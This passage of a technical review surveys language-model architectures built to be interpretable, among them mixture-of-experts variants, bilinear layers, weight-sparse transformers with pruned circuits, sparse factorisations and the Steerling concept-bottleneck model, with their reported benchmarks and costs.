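Chess is a convenient test because researchers know exactly what is on the board. For each property of the position, such as a white knight on a given square, Yang's group measured how well the best single neuron detected it. "Coverage" is the average of these scores, and "reconstruction" measures how well the neurons recover the whole board. Both have a maximum of 1. All the models use the same number of parameters per token.

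| Model | Prediction loss | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, GELU | 0.213 | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| SoLU | 0.216 | 0.306 | 0.343 |
| GEGLU (a gated layer) | 0.209 | 0.255 | 0.394 |
| Monet, horizontal | 0.210 | 0.312 | 0.528 |
| Monet, vertical | 0.212 | 0.283 | 0.482 |
| Ordinary MoE | 0.212 | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| MoE-X | 0.211 | 0.428 | 0.840 |

MoE-X had the best interpretability scores and a slightly lower loss than the ordinary dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. But MoE-X has four times as many MLP neurons in total, and coverage tends to rise with the number of neurons because it depends on the best neuron. Yang and colleagues started MoE-X from the weights of a trained dense model, so the two models weren't trained with equal compute.

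The ordinary MoE achieved nearly the same coverage without being designed for interpretability. Most of MoE-X's advantage in reconstruction came from the ReLU, which raised the score from 0.734 to 0.829 without the new router. SoLU and Monet scored lower than the ordinary dense model, and Yang's group argue that many claims of improved interpretability need to be re-examined. Their test may be unfair to Monet, though, because it appears to score neurons, while Park's group intend people to interpret whole experts.

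The English-language MoE-X models aren't the same size as the dense models they're compared with. The smaller MoE-X uses 180 million parameters per token and had a perplexity (e to the power of the loss) of 19.4 on web text, compared with 22.8 for a GPT-2 with 124 million parameters. An ordinary MoE of the same size as MoE-X is a better comparison. Its perplexity was 18.4, and its loss was about 0.06 nats lower than MoE-X's. At the larger size, with 555 million parameters per token, MoE-X's loss was about 0.04 nats lower than the ordinary MoE's.

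In an automated test on 1,000 random units, the smaller MoE-X's neurons were about as interpretable as the latents of an SAE trained on GPT-2. The larger MoE-X's neurons were more interpretable than those latents.

### Whether ordinary experts specialise

Many of the largest language models already use MoE layers to save compute. If the experts in these layers were already interpretable, nobody would have to give up capability for interpretability. In 2026, several groups tested whether they are and reached different conclusions.

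In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) tried to detect 58 concepts, including parts of speech and programming constructs, from a few neurons in each of 12 models. Single neurons in mixture-of-experts (MoE) experts did better than single neurons in dense models, and the advantage was larger when the router selected a smaller fraction of the experts. OLMoE, which uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters per token, did better than a dense 7-billion-parameter model from the same family.

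This comparison also gives MoE models more chances to succeed, because Herbst and colleagues used the best result from any expert in any layer. Qwen3-30B-A3B, one of the models they tested, has 48 layers with 128 experts each, or 6,144 experts in total. They also tested each expert only on tokens the router had sent to it, so the router had already done some of the sorting.

Herbst's group then ran an automated interpretability test on whole experts, measuring how well a description of each expert could be used to predict which texts would activate it. Most descriptions had an F1 score above 0.8. F1 combines the share of active cases found with the share of positive predictions that are correct. One of the experts mainly closes brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language.

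Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, explain why this score looks better than it is. Half of the texts in Herbst's test were positive examples, so answering "yes" every time would score 0.67. In their own test, only 15 percent of the texts were positive, so answering "yes" every time would score 0.26. Herbst's method scored 0.38 on this test with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b and 0.31 with OLMoE.

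Lasy and colleagues argue that experts specialise in collections of unrelated features. For each expert, they found the 20 SAE latents that best predicted when the router would select it, and grouped the latents' descriptions into about 50 topics. An expert with one subject would have all 20 latents in one topic, and random assignment would spread them over about 17. The latents covered about 11 topics on average in both models. One expert responded to C and C++ preprocessor directives and also to herbs and spices.

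They give two possible reasons for this. One is that unrelated topics rarely occur together, so they interfere less when they share an expert, just as rarely active features interfere less when they share neurons. The other is that training penalizes routers that use some experts much more than others, so if a batch of text covers only a few subjects, the router has to spread each subject over many experts.

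Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, found a more orderly relationship between experts and SAE latents in Qwen3-30B-A3B. They trained SAEs with about a million latents each on the outputs of three of the model's MoE layers. Since an MoE layer's output is a weighted sum of its experts' outputs, they could calculate exactly how much each expert contributed to a latent's response. They defined an expert as dominating a latent if it supplied at least 20 percent of the positive contributions on average. Between 57 and 62 percent of latents had exactly one dominating expert.

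The latents that an expert dominated usually shared a few themes. In layer 30, one expert specialised in Java and Android code, another in front-end web code, and a third in geography and weather.

These results are compatible with Lasy's. The numbers from Zhuo and colleagues imply that an expert in layer 30 dominates about 9,000 latents on average, so it can have a main theme and still respond to many unrelated things. Also, Lasy's group studied what makes the router select an expert, while Zhuo's group studied what the expert then contributes.

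*Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) reports a similar mixture, in which experts serve several domains but the router favours an expert for a domain when it contains unusually many of that domain's neurons. *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) argues that experts specialise less than this, because a "standing committee" of them serves every domain.

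An ordinary expert is therefore too large a unit to have one meaning, though its neurons may come closer to having one meaning each than those of a dense model. Using far more experts might help, as Park's group intended, but Lasy's group note that a very large number of experts is more than is optimal for a given amount of training compute.

### Bilinear MLPs

An ordinary MLP is hard to understand from its weights alone because its nonlinear function makes each neuron's effect depend on the input in a complicated way, so researchers usually have to run the model on many texts to see what activates each neuron. Sharkey proposed bilinear layers as an alternative in 2023, and Pearce, Dooms and colleagues developed them into a method for interpreting weights in 2024.

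A bilinear layer keeps the two weighted sums that gated neurons in many recent models multiply together, but removes the nonlinear function from one of them:

- gated neuron: (w · x) × σ(v · x)
- bilinear neuron: (w · x) × (v · x)

The bilinear neuron's value is a sum of products of pairs of inputs. The layer's effect along any chosen output direction is also such a sum, which a symmetric matrix B can represent exactly as xᵀBx. Standard linear algebra then splits B into eigenvectors qᵢ, which are at right angles to each other, and eigenvalues λᵢ:

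- xᵀBx = λ₁(q₁ · x)² + λ₂(q₂ · x)² + …

Each term shows how strongly one input direction raises or lowers the output, and researchers can rank the terms without running the model on any text. For example, a neuron that computes x₁ × x₂ has eigenvectors (1, 1)/√2, with eigenvalue ½, and (1, −1)/√2, with eigenvalue −½. For the input (3, 1), the first direction contributes 4 and the second −1, which add up to the correct value of 3.

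This decomposition is exact for one layer, but someone still has to work out what the input directions mean. Stacking layers also makes the formulas more complicated, since two bilinear layers in a row produce products of four inputs.

The chess comparison gives only indirect evidence about how well a true bilinear layer would perform or how readable it would be. Yang's group used GEGLU to represent this family, and it had the lowest loss of all the models but also the lowest coverage. However, GEGLU keeps a GELU on one of its two weighted sums, so its weights can't be decomposed in this way. The coverage test also scores individual neurons, whereas the bilinear method reads eigenvectors that combine many neurons. Yang's group include the bilinear work among designs that researchers have often tested only on toy-scale tasks.

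### Codebook features

Codebook features, a method from Tamkin and colleagues, constrain the activations directly. The model replaces each activation with a combination of a few vectors from a learned codebook, and the next layers receive only this combination. Training minimizes both the error in predicting text and the error in approximating the original activation. Like SAE features, the codes need no human labels. But the model is trained with the approximation in place, so later layers can't depend on anything the codes leave out.

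According to Gao and colleagues, the published tests cover only relatively small language models and a few tasks, and most other models built to be interpretable haven't been tested at large scale either. They add that sparsity doesn't guarantee clear meanings, so a code the model uses directly could still stand for several unrelated things.

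## Training transformers with almost all weights set to zero

Most of the designs in the previous section limit how many units are active at once but leave the connections dense. An ordinary MLP neuron has a weight for every entry of the residual stream, so working out what it computes requires considering thousands of inputs. In November 2025, OpenAI researchers tried removing most of the connections instead. *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes a network with many more neurons than usual, each with only a few dozen connections.

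Weight sparsity also rules out interference weights, which connect two features only because their directions overlap and not because the connection is useful. A forum post from the project, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, describes the absence of these weights as the method's big advantage.

Weight sparsity also makes the individual entries of the residual stream, called channels, meaningful, because rotating the stream would fill the model's matrices with nonzero weights. When a neuron can use only a few channels, training favors giving each concept its own channel.

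### Keeping only the largest weights

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers similar to GPT-2 on Python code generated by GPT-4 models. (Leo Gao was also the first author of OpenAI's 2024 work on SAEs.) Most of the transformers had eight layers and 2,048 channels. Training works as follows:

1. The optimizer, a variant of Adam, updates every weight, including those that are currently zero.
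2. After each update, the training code keeps the weights furthest from zero in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. Every matrix keeps the same fraction of its weights.
3. That fraction starts at 1 and falls steadily over the first half of training, or the first 80 percent for the largest and sparsest models. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero at the end.

A weight that has been set to zero can become nonzero again later in training. Suppose a matrix has four weights, (0.90, −0.05, 0, 0), and only the two largest in magnitude are kept. If the optimizer changes them to (0.91, −0.02, 0.03, 0.01), the third weight is now larger in magnitude than the second, so the third is kept and the second is set to zero. Training can therefore search for useful connections as well as adjust their strengths.

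The models also have mildly sparse activations. Each layer keeps only the quarter of values furthest from zero wherever it reads from or writes to the residual stream, and at its neurons and attention channels. Stricter limits gave a worse combination of capability and interpretability.

One part of the model, a table with a score for every pair of tokens, remains dense. It predicts the next token from the current one alone. The table is easy to understand, and with it, the sparse weights don't need to store which tokens often follow each other.

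### Pruning the model to a circuit

Even a sparse model contains far more connections than are needed for one behaviour. Gao and colleagues therefore wrote 20 simple Python tasks in which the model must choose between two possible next tokens. In one, it must close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it must follow a variable's name with ".add" if the variable is a set or "+=" if it is a string.

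For each task, the researchers look for the smallest circuit that still performs it. A circuit consists of nodes and edges. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to a residual channel, and an edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. A neuron that reads from one channel and writes to one channel counts as three nodes and two edges.

Each node has a learned mask. If the mask is positive, the node works normally. If it is negative, the node's activation is frozen at its average over the pretraining data. Like L0, this on-off switch provides no useful gradient, so training substitutes the slope of a smooth curve. Training minimizes the task loss plus a penalty for every node kept. A final search then finds the fewest nodes that reach a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of 86 percent for the correct token.

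To find the circuits, Gao's team retuned the pruning settings for every combination of model and task, which took 256 pruning runs each time. They also checked the circuits by removing a circuit's nodes and leaving the rest of the model intact, and this severely damaged performance on the task.

### How one model closes a string

The team chose three circuits that looked simple and spent about a day studying each by hand. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and understanding it requires knowing how an attention head copies information. The head computes a query for the current token and a key for each token it can attend to. It attends most to tokens whose keys match the query, and copies information from their value vectors.

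1. Two neurons in the first MLP respond to the opening quotation mark. One is positive for either kind of mark, while the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. An attention head in layer 10 uses the first neuron's signal as its key. The last token's query is always positive, so the head attends to the opening mark and ignores the text in between.
3. The head uses the second neuron's signal as its value, and copies it to the last token.
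4. A positive value makes the model predict a double closing mark, and a negative one makes it predict a single mark.

Gao's team tested the simplification of treating the query as constant. Replacing the real query with a constant raised the model's loss on the pretraining data by 0.000026 nats, compared with 0.000147 nats for removing the query. Some of the nodes kept their meaning outside the task. Throughout the pretraining data, the channel that carries the type of quotation mark was positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and close to zero elsewhere. The team picked this example because it was unusually clean.

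The two neurons and the head's channels have 41 edges in total, and the circuit uses 9 of them. The team thinks that with so few edges, someone could have found this circuit by following the connections, without a set of test prompts.

### A circuit that predicts its own mistakes

The second circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. The token for an opening bracket activates three residual channels. An attention head in layer 2 combines them and, because its query is almost zero, attends equally to every token. Its output is therefore the average of the bracket signal over the whole context. A head in layer 4 turns this average into a yes-or-no output by activating only when the average is high enough.

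An average is a poor way to count brackets because it also depends on the length of the text. The table shows the expected failure, using invented numbers and a threshold of 0.07.

| Text | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Predicted ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 20 | 0.05 | One bracket (correct) |
| Nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | Two brackets (correct) |
| Flat list after a comment with an unmatched bracket | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | Two brackets (wrong) |
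| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | One bracket (wrong) |

Gao and colleagues found both mistakes in practice. An unmatched bracket in a code comment made the model close a flat list twice, and the full, unpruned model closed very long nested lists only once. Ordinary dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists. This is the study's best evidence that a sparse circuit can reveal something about how other models work, although the dense models might fail for a different reason.

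This circuit was harder to isolate. The short version has 7 nodes and 4 edges, but its six main channels have 283 edges to the rest of the model. To get it that small, the team also removed seemingly redundant parts, which had another 1,217 edges, and rescaled two nodes to compensate. They warn that careless rescaling can hide superposition.

The third explanation, for the variable type task, is only partial. When the code contains "current = set()", one attention head copies the variable's name onto the token for the set. When the name appears again later, a second head uses it to locate the set token and copies the type from there.

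### What sparsity costs and what width buys

Gao's team took a sparse model and a dense model with about the same pretraining loss and pruned both for each task. At any target loss, the sparse model's circuits were on average about 16 times smaller than the dense model's.

Setting more weights to zero in a model of fixed size made the circuits smaller but raised the pretraining loss. Making the model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same improved both, so extra width can make up for the capability lost to sparsity. A wider model has more places to put each connection, so the same number of nonzero weights can express more, and each neuron has fewer connections. Training on more data lowered the pretraining loss but generally made the circuits larger.

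The main result has held up in a small independent test. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, trained two-layer models on simple stories. On two tasks that involve pronouns, all three sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one. On a task about question marks, only two did, and by a smaller margin. Drori also argues that the pruned circuits can misrepresent what the full model does. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) found a similar difference without relying on pruned circuits. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, they could reliably describe when a weight matters for 15 and 9.6 percent of the nonzero weights in two sparse models, compared with 1.5 and 0.4 percent in two dense ones.

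Circuit size is an incomplete measure of interpretability. Some concepts in the OpenAI models are still spread over several nodes that also do other things, especially in the more complex tasks. Explaining when a node is active also isn't enough, because the strength of its activation can matter, as it does in the bracket circuit. Gao's team tested how much strength matters by allowing each node in a circuit only two values. The restriction generally did less damage in wider models, but it did more in models with sparser weights. Making weights sparser therefore shrinks circuits but can make each node harder to explain.

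The team also found it hard to scale the models beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable. A year later, the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still lists this as an open problem.

### Why the models need 100 to 1,000 times the compute

Gao and colleagues estimate that a weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as a dense model of comparable capability, both to train and to run. Ordinary matrix multiplication processes zeros like any other number, so if only 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero, 999 of every 1,000 multiplications are wasted.

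Skipping the zeros can be slower than multiplying them, as it was for the Expander SAE. Most of a GPU's speed comes from its Tensor Cores, circuits that multiply large solid blocks of numbers. An Nvidia H100 can do about 989 trillion operations per second on its Tensor Cores and about 60 trillion on its other circuits. The nonzero weights in these models are scattered irregularly, so code that skips the zeros has to use the slower circuits. In OpenAI's tests, skipping zeros this way was worthwhile only when fewer than 1 percent of the weights were nonzero. Tensor Cores can skip some zeros if at least two of every four neighbouring weights are zero, but this at most doubles their speed.

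Training poses further obstacles to saving computation. For each weight matrix, a training step needs three large multiplications: one for the forward pass, one to pass gradients back to the previous layer, and one to find the gradients of the weights. Only the first two involve the sparse matrix. The third multiplies two dense matrices, and its full result helps determine which weights to keep. Even if the first two were free of computation, about a third of the original work would remain. Adam's running averages are also dense, and discarding most of them made training noticeably worse. The weights are also far from sparse for much of the run, because the number of nonzero weights falls gradually.

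Some of this inefficiency is fixable. The team didn't use its fastest sparse code during training, so that it could change its experiments quickly, and many neurons died and wasted compute. In some experiments, reaching the final sparsity much faster gave a similar loss. But the team doesn't expect these models ever to be as efficient as dense ones, even on specialised chips. A chip that multiplies dense blocks of numbers can move them in bulk, whereas one built for scattered weights needs extra space for the wiring that takes each weight to the right place.

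Gao and colleagues conclude that nobody will be able to train an interpretable frontier model this way. They want to build a series of sparse models up to the level of GPT-3 and look for patterns in their circuits that also occur in larger dense models. The project's forum post describes the need for special pretraining as a downside that the researchers "put up with because it makes the circuits really clean".

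### Bridges to an existing dense model

The same study makes a first attempt to explain a dense model with a sparse one. Gao's team train the sparse model alongside an already trained dense model and connect the two with bridges, one before each attention layer and each MLP. Each bridge has an encoder that maps the dense model's activations to the sparse model's, and a decoder that does the reverse. A bridge resembles an SAE, except that its latents are the channels of a working language model.

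The training loss has four parts:

- the sparse model's own error in predicting text
- the error of each bridge in converting activations in both directions
- the difference from the dense model's predictions when the dense model processes the first layers and the sparse model finishes
- the same difference when the sparse model starts and the dense model finishes

The last two are meant to make the models' computations correspond layer by layer. A forward pass could switch between the models many times, but the team trained only on passes with a single switch.

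Both demonstrations used four-layer models. The team chose a channel in the sparse model by hand, measured how its activation differed between two versions of a prompt, and used the bridge to convert this difference into a change in the dense model's activations. The first channel represented the type of quotation mark, and the change made the dense model much more likely to predict a single quote when completing a double-quoted string. The second channel was strongly negative on lines that begin with "if", "while" or "except", which all end in a colon. When the dense model had just processed "return True", shifting its activations to reflect this channel's value after "while True" raised the probability of a colon, but less steeply than the first change raised that of a single quote.

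These results show that a channel in the sparse model can point to a direction that matters in the dense one, but not that the dense model uses the same circuit. The researchers call the results preliminary. Bridges still require training the sparse model, so they don't avoid the compute problem. The researchers suggest training it only on a narrow but important kind of text, such as examples of deception or refusal.

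### Splitting trained weights into sparse factors

The simplest alternative to sparse training is to delete the least important weights of a finished model. Pruning like this is often used to make models smaller, but *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) reports that it didn't lead to simpler circuits in two vision transformers. The paper proposes that this is because a model trained with sparse weights can organize its computation around them, while pruning only removes parts of a computation that developed without that constraint.

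Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, keep the trained computation but rewrite it. They approximate each weight matrix W as the product of two sparse matrices:

- W ≈ AB

Approximating a weight matrix as the product of two sparse matrices, A and B, creates a layer of new units between the original matrix's inputs and outputs. Each unit computes a weighted sum of some inputs, set by one column of A, and adds multiples of that sum to some outputs, set by one row of B. An algorithm improves A and B in turn to reproduce the original matrix's outputs on a sample of real activations. Researchers can then look for circuits among the new units.

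The method needs little data. For one MLP matrix in GPT-2 small, 16,384 tokens were enough to keep the increase in the model's loss below 0.001 nats. To reach a similar loss, Yan and colleagues trained transcoders, relatives of the SAE that learn to predict a component's output from its input, on about 2 million tokens. On four tasks, the sparse factors also gave circuits with fewer edges than the transcoders did. This is partly because of how transcoders are designed, since each transcoder latent connects to all 3,840 of the matrix's inputs and outputs, while the new units had about 1,500 connections on average. The method also worked on one matrix of Qwen3.5-27B.

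Replacing a whole model is harder, since the errors build up from layer to layer. Yan's team replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small, which gave a loss of 3.90 nats. They then fine-tuned the nonzero values while keeping their positions fixed, and the loss fell to 3.44. They also trained a model of the same shape with sparse weights from the start, which reached 3.45. The factorization and fine-tuning used 20.6 million tokens, compared with 2.9 billion for the sparse training, although the 20.6 million excludes GPT-2's original training data.

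This test is much weaker than it sounds, because only about 68 percent of the weights in each model were zero, compared with up to 99.9 percent in OpenAI's. The sparsely trained model also had no activation sparsity, and Yan's team evaluated it a little over halfway through its planned training. In the rewritten GPT-2, each new unit has about 730 connections on average, far more than a few dozen. The team examined the meaning of only six units, and four of them seemed to concern numbers, quantities or measurements. Different settings can produce different units from the same matrix. The rewritten model is also still an approximation, so it has a substitution loss, as an SAE does.

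### Sparse attention without sparse weights

Other parts of the computation may be easier to make sparse. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (Draye, Lei and colleagues, 2025) fine-tunes an already trained model so that its attention heads connect fewer pairs of tokens. Each pair gets a gate, and training closes as many gates as possible without letting the loss rise above a chosen target.

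OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, kept 0.44 percent of its connections between tokens, while its loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29 nats. GPT-2 kept 0.22 percent, and its loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50. Circuits for specific tasks needed up to four times fewer attention heads and up to 100 times fewer edges. Both models lost little capability, and OLMo-7B is far larger than any weight-sparse model. But the method doesn't change the MLP neurons, so it helps more with tracing where information goes than with understanding what it means.

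### The Sparse Transformer as a test of other methods

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) make activations much sparser than OpenAI did. They train a five-layer model only on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons and applies the TopK rule from SAEs, so only the eight strongest are active for each token.

This model scored 0.866 on an automated test of 100 neurons, where guessing would score 0.5. A dense model with the same loss scored 0.605, and one with the same number of neurons scored 0.667, so most of the benefit came from the sparsity and not the width. For the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", 11 neurons were enough to keep 95 percent of the probability of "eat". For 14 of 15 other prompts, 50 neurons or fewer were enough, with a median of 12. Each of these circuits explains one prediction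 and leaves attention intact, so its size isn't comparable with that of OpenAI's circuits, which have to work for a whole task.

Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 models to measure the cost, and fitted this formula to their losses:

- L = 1.696 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015)

Here M is the number of MLP neurons divided by the width of the residual stream, and K is the number of active neurons. Reducing K from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3 percent, which could be offset by making the model 2.3 times as wide. The main Sparse Transformer needs eight times as many neurons as the dense model with the same loss. Only eight of them affect the output, so if the software takes advantage of this, its MLPs need about four times as many multiplications as the dense model's. That is far less than 100 times, but the model is tiny and uses a very simple set of concepts.

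The model is also useful for testing SAEs, because its MLP output is a sum of a few vectors from a large fixed set, which is exactly the structure an SAE is designed to recover. Korznikov's team trained an SAE and a transcoder on it, each with the right number of latents and the right number active. The average cosine similarity between a real vector and its closest match among the learned directions was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE. The SAE could have represented the vectors perfectly, but it didn't learn them. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's own units. Learning how a layer maps inputs to outputs, as a transcoder does, seems to be a better guide to them.

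In a second experiment, the team trained a dense MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the sparse layers, and the result looked much like superposition. About 150 sparse neurons accounted for most of each dense neuron's activity. One dense neuron combined sparse neurons for body parts, verbs after "they", words that follow "together" and expressions of time. This shows that compressing a sparse network can produce polysemantic neurons, but ordinary language models, unlike this dense layer, are not trained to copy a sparse one.

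## Building labelled concepts into the model

Weight-sparse transformers have units that are easier to interpret, but people still have to work out what each unit means after training. With a concept bottleneck, researchers choose a list of named concepts before training, then train the model to make its predictions through them.

### Why a plain bottleneck loses information

Koh and colleagues introduced concept bottleneck models for classification in 2020. One part of the network estimates how strongly each concept on a predefined list applies to the input, and a second part computes the output from those estimates alone. A bird classifier might estimate wing colour and beak shape, then use them to predict the species. Training needs labels for the concepts as well as for the answers. If the second part is linear, the output is a weighted sum of the concept estimates, which shows how much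 each concept contributed.

The trouble is that the output can depend only on what the list covers. Suppose a language model has to complete "The capital of France is", and its only active concepts are "France" and "cities". Nothing in them favours "Paris" over "Lyon". Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, write the problem as two inequalities:

- I(Y; Ŷ) ≤ I(Y; C) ≤ I(Y; Z)

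Here Z is the input, C the concepts, Y the correct output and Ŷ the prediction, and I measures how much information one quantity holds about another. The concepts come from the input, so they can't hold more information about the correct output than the input does. The second part of the model may then fail to use all of that information, for instance if it is linear and the correct output depends on the square of a concept.

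Later designs mostly add a side channel for whatever the concepts miss, but the model may then use the side channel and ignore the concepts. To prevent this, CB-LLM, an earlier concept-bottleneck language model, uses adversarial training to remove concept information from the side channel, according to the 2026 survey by Gao and colleagues. Its concepts covered narrow tasks, such as sorting news into world, sport, business and technology. Concept embedding models instead represent each concept with a vector, which can hold more detail than a single number.

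Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from the company Guide Labs, applies the idea to general text. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe training it with more than 33,000 named concepts and a side channel.

### Atlas: labelling the training data

No existing concept library was broad enough for a language model's training data, so Guide Labs built one with a pipeline called Atlas:

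1. The team split 6.6 million documents into 44 million chunks of about 150 tokens each, or 256 for mathematics and code. An open language model, Mistral Small 3.1, gave each chunk 10 to 15 short tags for things like its subject, purpose and tone. This produced 14 million different tags.
2. An algorithm grouped tags with similar meanings, such as "missing pet" and "missing dog", into 80,000 clusters. The team discarded about 17,000 that Mistral rated as incoherent, and Mistral wrote a name and a one-sentence description for each of the others.
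3. The team merged near-duplicates, which left about 33,600 concepts. Roughly 80 tones, 38 kinds of demographic reference and 8 labels relevant to AI alignment brought the total to 33,732.
4. A small annotator model learned to assign these labels and then processed the full corpus of 11 billion chunks, or about 1.5 trillion tokens.

The labels became less accurate at each step. Mistral, which had also written the tags and names, rated how relevant the labels were to their chunks on a scale from 1 to 5, where 2 means weakly present and 3 moderately present. The original tags averaged 3.62, the concepts derived from them 3.50, and the annotator's predictions, which Steerling learned from, only 2.94. People who rated small samples of the tags and concepts gave scores about 0.4 points higher.

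To check that the names mean something to people, Guide Labs ran a study with "lifted words", which are words that occur unusually often in a concept's chunks. A word that makes up 2 percent of the text in those chunks and 0.1 percent of the text overall has a lift of 20. Nine people saw the lifted words for 100 concepts, but not the names, and tried to name each concept. They said the words formed a recognizable concept in 55 percent of responses and called them incoherent or noisy in 17 percent.

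Eight people then rated how well different names fitted the words for 34 of the concepts, without knowing where the names came from. Atlas names averaged 3.98 out of 5, names written by other participants 3.50, and names borrowed from similar concepts 2.72 or less. The comparison slightly favours Atlas, because Mistral wrote the Atlas names from the tags, while the participants had only the lifted words. The 34 concepts are also only a tenth of a percent of the library. More importantly, the study tests whether a name fits the labelled text, not whether Steerling's internal version of the concept has the same meaning.

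### How a score splits into concepts

Steerling's concept module sits between the last transformer layer and the output layer. It divides the final activation h into three channels:

- h = k + u + r

To compute the known channel, k, the module estimates a value between 0 and 1 for each Atlas concept, multiplies it by a vector learned for that concept, and adds up the results. It computes the unknown channel, u, the same way from 101,196 further concepts, which have no labels and take on their meanings during training. The residual, r, is whatever remains of h.

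The output layer is linear. A token's score is the dot product of h with that token's output vector, so the score is also a sum of contributions from the three channels. In an invented two-dimensional example, suppose the text so far is "In the last minute the striker scored a" and h = (2, 1). The output vector is (2, 0.5) for "goal" and (−0.5, 2) for "loan".

| Part of h | Value | Vector | Adds to "goal" | Adds to "loan" |
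|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known: football matches | 0.8 | (2, 0) | 3.20 | −0.80 |
| Known: personal finance | 0.1 | (0, 3) | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| One unknown concept | 0.5 | (0.4, 1) | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| Residual | – | (0.2, 0.2) | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Total score | | | 4.50 | 1.00 |

The difference of 3.5 makes "goal" about 33 times as likely as "loan". Setting the football concept to zero and leaving everything else fixed, including the residual, would lower the score for "goal" to 1.3 and raise the score for "loan" to 1.8. A reader can predict both new scores from the table without running the model again.

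The parts would add up exactly even if the concepts were poor, though, because the residual is defined as whatever the concepts leave over. An SAE at the same place would split the scores just as exactly if researchers added its error back as a separate term. Steerling therefore explains a lot only if the named part is large and the names are right, and training has to achieve both.

### Training the module

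Steerling's training loss is the sum of four terms with equal weights:

- The language modelling loss is the error in predicting text from the module's output.
- The concept loss compares the module's estimates with the Atlas labels.
- The reconstruction loss trains the unknown channel to match what is left of h after subtracting the concepts that the labels call for.
- The independence loss penalizes linear correlations between the known and unknown channels, so that they don't carry the same information.

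Atlas labels whole chunks, but the module makes an estimate for every token. The concept loss therefore uses the probability that the concept appears at least once in the chunk, which is high if even one token's estimate is high. If the estimates for three tokens are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, the probability is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2 ≈ 0.84.

A known concept can also pick up information that its name doesn't mention, which researchers call leakage. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. The concept's contribution to a score would be numerically correct, but its label would mislead readers. To prevent this, the output layer at first receives the Atlas labels instead of the module's own estimates. Over the first half of pretraining, the share of cases that use the labels falls from 100% to 50%. In a smaller test model, letting the share fall to zero didn't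 hurt capability, but the words that each concept favoured matched its name much less well (about 2.6 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.7).

Guide Labs also kept the residual. Removing it from the smaller model forced every prediction through the concepts, but reduced accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations, from 36 to 31 percent. To discourage the model from depending on the residual, the team randomly switched it off during part of training.

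The team pretrained Steerling on 1.2 trillion tokens, then trained it on another 150 billion in a stage called mid-training. By the end of it, the output layer received only the module's own estimates. The team also limited each token to 32 known and 128 unknown concepts, since a list of thousands of contributions would be useless to a reader.

### Why Steerling is a diffusion model

Most language models predict text from left to right, but Steerling is a masked diffusion model, trained to restore tokens that have been replaced with a mask token. To generate text, it starts with a block of 64 masks and fills them in over several steps, in any order. When predicting each token, it can use everything in that token's block and in earlier blocks.

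Guide Labs chose diffusion for three reasons. First, it makes it easier to measure how much each word of the prompt influenced an answer. The usual method is to remove the word and see what changes, but an ordinary model hasn't been trained on text with gaps, so its response may be meaningless. Steerling was trained on masked text throughout and has learned to treat masks as missing information. Second, diffusion suits concepts that span several words, because the model works on a whole block of tokens together. Third, when someone steers the model towards a concept, the model can express it anywhere in the block.

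The concept module itself doesn't need diffusion. The team also trained smaller left-to-right models with the same module for its scaling experiments.

### What the four metrics measure

Guide Labs defined four interpretability metrics and measured them after pretraining, after mid-training and after the final training to follow instructions.

| Metric | Better when | Pretrained | Mid-trained | Instruction-tuned |
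|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | lower | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss | lower | 1.907 | 1.546 | 2.863 |
| Concept contribution | higher | 0.851 | 0.876 | 0.893 |
| Known concept alignment (1 to 5) | higher | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |

Concept contribution is the share of a score's total magnitude that comes from the known and unknown channels together. For "goal" in the example above, it is (3.35 + 0.65) / 4.5 = 0.89, close to Steerling's real average of 0.876. But the named concepts supply only 3.35 / 4.5 = 0.74. A high concept contribution therefore means that little of the prediction goes through the residual, but not necessarily that most of it comes from named concepts. The unknown channel matters too, since compressing the vectors of the unknown concepts in the smaller test model lowered the contribution from about 0.90 to 0.80.

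Steerling's concept loss of 0.002 is, on its own, poor evidence that the module recognizes concepts. The loss is an average over 33,732 concepts, nearly all of which are absent from any given chunk. In one test, the annotator assigned about eight labels per chunk. A module that gave every concept the same probability, 8 in 33,732, regardless of the text would have a loss of about 0.0022, which also rounds to 0.002.

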